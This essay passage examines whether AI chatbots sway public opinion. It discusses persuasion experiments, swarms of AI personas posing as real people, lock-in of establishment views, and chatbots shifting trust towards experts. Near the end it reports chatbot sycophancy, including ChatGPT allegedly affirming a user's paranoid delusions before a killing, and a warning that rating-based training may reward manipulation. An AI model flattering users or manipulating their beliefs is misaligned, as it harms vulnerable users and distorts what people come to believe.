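Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by 9 points at most, and the researchers could not rule out chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false will damage their reputation. That caution should slow the spread of falsehoods from person to person, but it offers no protection when people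 vote, because their votes are secret.

### Champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of Williams's ceiling. It compared newer models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. In conversations meant to raise money for Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI increased donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7.

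The AI's advantage came from its speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

This partly supports Williams, because at human speed the AI was no more persuasive than a very good debater. The AI's effect of about 13 points is also not far above the nearly 12 points that the newer GPT-4o reached in the 2025 experiments, although the issues and instructions differed. Persuasion may well have a ceiling, but AI can get closer to it than people can because it can make dozens of claims in a few minutes.

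The results also fit poorly with his account of what people accept. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied. An AI at full speed made 37 claims on average, too many for people to check during a fast conversation. In Williams's example, a reader can check a suspicious news story against the BBC, but checking every claim from one of these chats would mean doing that dozens of times.

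Williams was right that changes of mind tend to fade, though a small part of this effect remained. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect had lasted a month.

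### From the laboratory to an election

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Participants in the 2025 British experiments did more than the fee required, averaging seven exchanges when two were enough to collect it. But a voter at home has to start the conversation, keep reading long replies about policy, and ignore everything else on the phone. Rand told Waldron that getting people to engage is hard. Vargiu and Nai add that outside the laboratory many opposing messages compete for the same voter.

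Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, but it still shifted their views. But knowing this may put people off starting a conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade, in an experiment that asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or a campaign's chatbot had contacted them. In another experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

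A rough calculation, for illustration only, shows how much depends on reach. Rand said that about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, changed their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of all voters, every one of them a supporter of its opponent, to talk to its chatbot a month before the election. Suppose also that each change is a full switch to the campaign's candidate, and that a third of the switches last. With the American figure, the share of voters who switch for good is:

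0.05 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about 0.13 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points, so the campaign would have had to reach about 9% of voters there to overturn the result. With the Polish figure, the margin moves by 0.33 points. Karol Nawrocki won Poland's presidency in 2025 by 1.8 points, so the campaign would have had to reach about 27% of voters there.

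If the conversations took place in the last few days of the campaign, before the effect had faded, the American estimate would triple to 0.4 points, enough to overturn the result in Georgia with the original 5%. But the calculation assumes that only one side has a chatbot, and a rival's chatbot would cancel some of the effect. So AI could decide a very close election, but only if a campaign can persuade many of its opponents to talk to its chatbot.

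### Fake crowds

Williams expects attention and reputation to stay scarce however easy content becomes to produce. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Rand, Pennycook and van der Linden, describe a way around both limits in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026). One operator could run a network of thousands of AI-run personas that pose as ordinary people. The personas would join existing online communities, pick up the local slang, test which messages get a response, and stay for months. Identical posts exposed older bots, but each of these personas would write differently.

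They see false consensus as the main danger. People judge what is normal or believable partly by what others around them seem to think, so a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular. This challenges Williams better than the usual warning about a flood of fakes, because his argument about reputation concerns individual sources, and none of a swarm's personas needs to be well known as long as they seem to agree independently. Personas could also slowly earn trust by being pleasant company in a forum, which would take a human propagandist far more work than an AI.

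The evidence is mostly about the parts of such a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which AI wrote credible propaganda or shifted firm beliefs, and fabricated news outlets that already operate. They present no case of a swarm measurably changing public opinion. They also acknowledge that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content.

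Schroeder and colleagues blame that failure on human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, all of which AI could fix. On Williams's theory, the cause was that only people who already wanted such material paid attention to it. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, better automation should carry propaganda to people outside that 1%, whereas Williams's theory implies that it should mostly supply the same people with more. Nobody has yet shown which happens, and the lack of known cases does not settle the question. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) wrote that he knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identifies large influence operations run with AI.

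Some of what swarms might do requires no persuasion. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or a candidate until the target leaves public life, and nothing in Williams's premises suggests this would fail. Another of the article's predictions is closer to his view. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to rely on famous names and large followings as they realise how many accounts are fake. Reputation would then matter even more, and ordinary people without one would find it harder to be heard.

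In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a case much like Williams's. They expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits, because most people will still consume little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to achieve on a large scale. But they think AI will help groups with few resources, which can now produce content and monitor others without a large staff. This is also a forecast, but the drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 supports their view that lasting change is hard to achieve.

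But that drop followed only one or a few conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk to AI many times, and that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Williams declined to make a prediction about this longer period. A propagandist would struggle to get anyone to come back that often, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. The companies that run those chatbots therefore have the audience that Williams thinks propagandists will lack.

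## Could AI strengthen experts and governments instead?

In the last premise of his February 2024 essay, Williams predicted that the establishment in Western democracies would always have more powerful AI than its challengers. By "the establishment" he means governments, international organisations, mainstream media and large companies, and he reasons that greater resources are part of what makes them the establishment. People who worry about disinformation mostly have in mind what he calls counter-establishment content, meaning messages that contradict the consensus of these institutions and of experts. "Anything that anti-establishment propagandists can do with AI, the establishment can do better," he wrote, and he expected this to include detecting and countering its challengers' narratives online.

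His example was GPT-4. It readily argued for vaccines but was very hard to coax into arguing against them, and it would debunk Trump's claim of a stolen election but not defend it. This shows that a developer's rules favoured establishment views, not that the establishment had more powerful AI. A propagandist can avoid such rules by running a freely downloadable model.

### The danger of lock-in

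If the premise is right, the biggest threat would be that AI locks in establishment narratives and drowns out dissent, which is nearly the opposite of what most people fear. Williams quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that the establishment would have a big advantage in propaganda bots even before social media companies banned its opponents' bots. Williams called this threat an important worry, but a radically different one from the World Economic Forum's.

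*AI-Driven Persuasion Technologies and Democratic Governance* examines a related danger, using a mathematical model in which elites use AI to change which policies people want. In the model, cheaper persuasion gives elites a reason either to polarize the public or to create "semi-lock" regions, where opinion is cohesive and hard to change. A powerful group might therefore want to use AI to divide the public rather than to lock in its opinions.

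The Effective Altruism Forum reader who had called Williams's arguments "handwavy" expected the establishment's AI to be only slightly better than its challengers'. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a persuasive model small enough to run on a laptop, which gives this some support. The reader also doubted that propaganda from one side cancels propaganda from the other. If people mostly see content that suits their beliefs, a government's excellent case for vaccines may never reach the people who see a mediocre campaign against them. Williams can hardly dispute this, because he argues that persuasion is hard partly because people choose their sources.

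He replied that he had never said a victory for establishment propaganda would be good, and that he considered it a real danger. He only wanted to correct the assumption that AI will help nobody but disinformation campaigns. That is fair, but it means the premise gives little reason to worry less about those campaigns.

Another commenter questioned whether people mainly fear counter-establishment propaganda, suggesting that in a polarized country they also fear propaganda from a president they dislike. This objection has become stronger since 2024, because the American government has the establishment's resources but now often disagrees with the experts and newspapers that Williams groups with it. The South African columnist Chris Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, describes White House videos that made the war in Iran look like an enjoyable game. An official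 boasted that the videos had received over three billion impressions in four days.

### From gatekeepers to chatbots

Williams argued in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, an October 2025 essay on Conspicuous Cognition, that social media's main effect was to remove gatekeepers, the editors and broadcasters who used to decide which opinions reached the public. He wrote that earlier inventions such as the printing press and television had enlarged the audience for information but left its production mostly to wealthy elites. Once anyone could publish, culturally conservative and populist views that many people already held became visible and normal. He blamed algorithms less than most critics do, because he thought they largely serve existing demand. On his account, social media might therefore threaten liberal democracy by giving the public too direct a say.

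He turned to AI in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on 3 March 2026. He calls large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "a technocratising force", meaning that they shift influence over public opinion back towards experts. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that he built on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes "diverging" media, which give people more varied accounts of the world, from "converging" media, which give them similar ones. The printing press was diverging because it let Protestants spread their ideas as earlier heretics could not. Television was converging in the mid-1960s, when 90% of American sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three similar newscasts. Matthews thinks chatbots resemble the newscasts because a chatbot behaves in basically the same way for everyone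 until a user supplies context.

Williams's argument relies partly on commercial incentives. A social media company can profit from a post whether or not it is true, but AI companies compete to sell expert-level intelligence, and they risk lawsuits and a damaged reputation if their products spread dangerous falsehoods. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of law firms, which will not pay for inaccurate summaries of case law. A company could build a model that is accurate for lawyers and flattering for everyone else, but Vox considers this hard without making the model worse at its work.

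The other part of the mechanism is the way chatbots talk. Human experts have limited time and can be condescending, so accepting a correction from one may feel like a loss of status. A chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts, however odd, for as long as the person keeps asking, and Vox adds that nobody else sees the person back down. The columnist Richard Hanania (2026) thinks everyday use also builds trust. He was amazed when ChatGPT correctly explained why his car was dripping fluid, and he expects people who rely on AI this way to consult it about politics too. This would help explain why someone who distrusts newspapers and universities might accept much the same conclusions from a chatbot.

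Williams calls the claim "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own extensive use of LLMs. According to Hvylya, he also thinks that most people pay little attention to politics and that communication technologies matter less than deeper political and economic forces. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in the information people receive. He expects chatbots to have a technocratising effect only "at the margin", though he thinks that could still be important.

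### Can chatbots persuade in only one direction?

In 2024 Williams wrote that political persuasion is extremely hard, but in 2026 he expected chatbots to shift public opinion. The two claims are compatible up to a point. He always accepted that people change their minds when they hear good arguments from a source they trust. A popular chatbot has earned some of that trust, unlike a propagandist with no reputation, and its users come to it with their own questions. He also expected the shift to happen "at the margin", which is consistent with persuasion being hard.

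But none of this explains why the effect should favour experts, since patience and politeness would be just as useful to a chatbot that argued against vaccines. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o became clearly better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them only when the researchers told it to use accurate arguments, an instruction that a propagandist would not give.

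Williams's answer therefore has to depend on who supplies chatbots and who uses them. Most people choose a general-purpose chatbot because it is useful, and the companies that make such chatbots profit from accuracy. An extremist can build a persuasive chatbot but, like an extremist who starts a blog, will struggle to find an audience that trusts it. This fits Williams's argument about reputation well, but it makes the public's protection depend on the commercial interests of a few companies, which could change. In the 2024 essay, much of that protection came from people's own stubbornness.

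Williams's theory of the marketplace of rationalizations holds that people will pay for justifications of what they already want to believe, which is a reason to think some company might sell chatbots that provide them. Hanania replies that most people ignore politics when they shop. Conservative influencers once promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" that turned out to be a rebranded Chinese model normally sold for $119, and hardly anyone uses a right-wing alternative to Amazon. He adds that nobody wants to be openly brainwashed, so a chatbot that advertised its bias would find few customers.

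In Williams's theory, too, a rationalization has to look like honest evidence, so a chatbot that flattered people while seeming neutral might sell well. Users don't even need a special product, because they can ask an ordinary chatbot for the best case for their side and get a selection of true facts.

### Testing for convergence

Some evidence from actual use favours Williams. Thomas Renault and co-authors examined 1,671,841 requests for fact-checks that people on X sent to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, or to its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in few, according to Vox, and their answers moved users towards the chatbots' conclusions. When the researchers ran Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.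 But people on X were using a different version of Grok, so this is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the answers they received.

Hanania notes that Republican accounts asked for more checks than Democratic ones, and that they asked about fellow Republicans' posts roughly twice as often as about Democrats' posts. Yet both chatbots were more likely to rate Republican posts as untrue, which made them a poor tool for users who only wanted support for their side. Some users may have hoped for a different answer, though, and people who ask for a fact-check are probably more curious than those who scroll past.

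In a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect across politics as a whole. His data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to the linguistics blog Language Log, which credits Williams with the word "technocratising". Burn-Murdoch found that Grok nudged conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four drew hardliners on both sides towards more moderate positions and almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

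No people took part in these conversations, however. James Rosen-Birch explained in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch had used language models to play the users, drawing their opinions from the survey, and had then calculated each user's final position as a weighted average:

final position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

On a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), a user at 100 who talks to a chatbot at 40 ends at 88 if the chatbot's weight is 20%, but at 98.8 if it is 2%. The formula moves every hardliner towards the centre as long as the chatbot is less extreme, so the analysis shows what chatbots say about politics but assumes that people will move. Burn-Murdoch cited Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* paper for the 20%, but, as Rosen-Birch points out, the chatbots in that study had been instructed to persuade.

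The blog From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) criticises the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, its author concluded that the survey questions exaggerated the differences between the parties, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the people the chatbots "moderated" were not very extreme.

### Flattery and delusion

Rosen-Birch also accused Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. This is unfair, since Burn-Murdoch says the results held when the chatbots had information about a user's politics. But a simulated user is a poor substitute for someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. Vox describes the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who told ChatGPT about his paranoid delusions for months. It eventually affirmed them and allegedly helped push him towards killing his mother.

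Such cases are rare, and Matthews suspects they mostly follow very long conversations. He expects companies to be more careful if they might have to pay victims large sums, though he says sycophancy is his biggest doubt about his own theory. The incentives are mixed, because companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings of their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this method may reward models for manipulating users. Vox says a company losing the competition for business customers might deliberately build a more flattering chatbot to keep people talking.

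Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation create real biases. He still expects chatbots to be much more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use (quoted in From Arse to Elbow). This is the right comparison for the average user, who might otherwise rely on a podcaster, but it is less helpful for someone in a delusional state, who might otherwise have talked to a worried friend.

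Several researchers who ran the persuasion experiments, including Hackenburg, Costello and Rand, also co-wrote *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: manipulating people, weakening their reasoning by doing their thinking for them, and narrowing the range of ideas as people and AI systems keep learning from each other's output. Yang and colleagues think the narrowing has already begun and might later give way to fragmentation. Like Williams, they believe AI could greatly improve public knowledge, but they do not expect this to happen by default.

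### When the experts are wrong

The convergence Matthews describes is close to the narrowing that worries Yang and colleagues, and its value depends on whether the consensus is correct. Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, which would gather facts scientifically and explain them to the public. But Williams grants that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that it could be dangerous if people's views became less diverse. From Arse to Elbow argues more sharply that chatbots express conventional wisdom and marginalise fringe opinions, some of which will turn out to be right. This is a milder form of the lock-in that Alexander described, and it can happen without propaganda bots.

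The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to weaken experts. He argues that experts have "intellectual market power" and can get away with exaggerating because laypeople find their claims hard to check. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19 and often dismissed critics by citing his own credentials. Raoult's first study did not assign the treatment at random and left several patients with poor outcomes out of the final analysis, and his second had no control group. Page asked ChatGPT about the drug and got a clear answer in plain English that most people could not have worked out for themselves.

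Page and Williams disagree less than this suggests. In Page's example, the chatbot sided with most scientists against one of them, so individual experts lost authority while the consensus gained it. Their predictions would differ if chatbots helped people find mistakes in the consensus. The Raoult case cannot show whether they do, because the scientific question was settled long before 2026. In March 2020, a chatbot would have had no consensus to report, though it could have pointed out the missing control group. Page also accepts that LLMs tend to lean left on economics and culture, partly because educated professionals wrote so much of the text they learn from. That lean would make LLMs worse at catching errors these professionals share.

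### Who controls the answers?

An AI system that answers everyone's questions is also worth controlling. Roper objects that, in Williams's argument, the owners of AI companies replace newspaper owners as gatekeepers, and that they have even less interest in challenging the powerful.

xAI has already shown what can go wrong. In July 2025 it updated Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler". Hanania blames Musk's attempt to make an "anti-woke" chatbot, which Musk soon abandoned. He concludes that a company cannot force its owner's politics on a model without ruining it. Grok's later behaviour gives him some support. After an immigration agent killed Renée Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over, and Grok told users that the video did not support this.

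But the July update failed publicly because it was so crude. Hanania himself says that Grok still has a subtle right-wing tilt, and From Arse to Elbow notes that the leanings Burn-Murdoch measured match the owners' preferences. A small bias like this does not make a chatbot worse at writing code, so the commercial pressure Williams relies on would do little to remove it. Governments could go further. Vox raises the possibility that an authoritarian state might make the main chatbots endorse its account of events. DeepSeek's centre-left score is not evidence against this, because the survey covered American politics rather than subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

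Outsiders can also influence chatbots' answers through the material that chatbots read. In *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026), a podcast published in December, Elizabeth Stiff and Dominique Lazanski of the Archai Institute for AI Analysis discuss how Russian disinformation is getting into chatbots' answers about Ukraine. This avoids the obstacle Williams considers most important, because a fabricated website with no readers or reputation can still mislead people if a chatbot they trust repeats what it says. Companies that care about accuracy have a reason to filter out such sites, but they also need good sources to replace them, and Vox warns that chatbots are already taking revenue from the news organisations that supply those sources.
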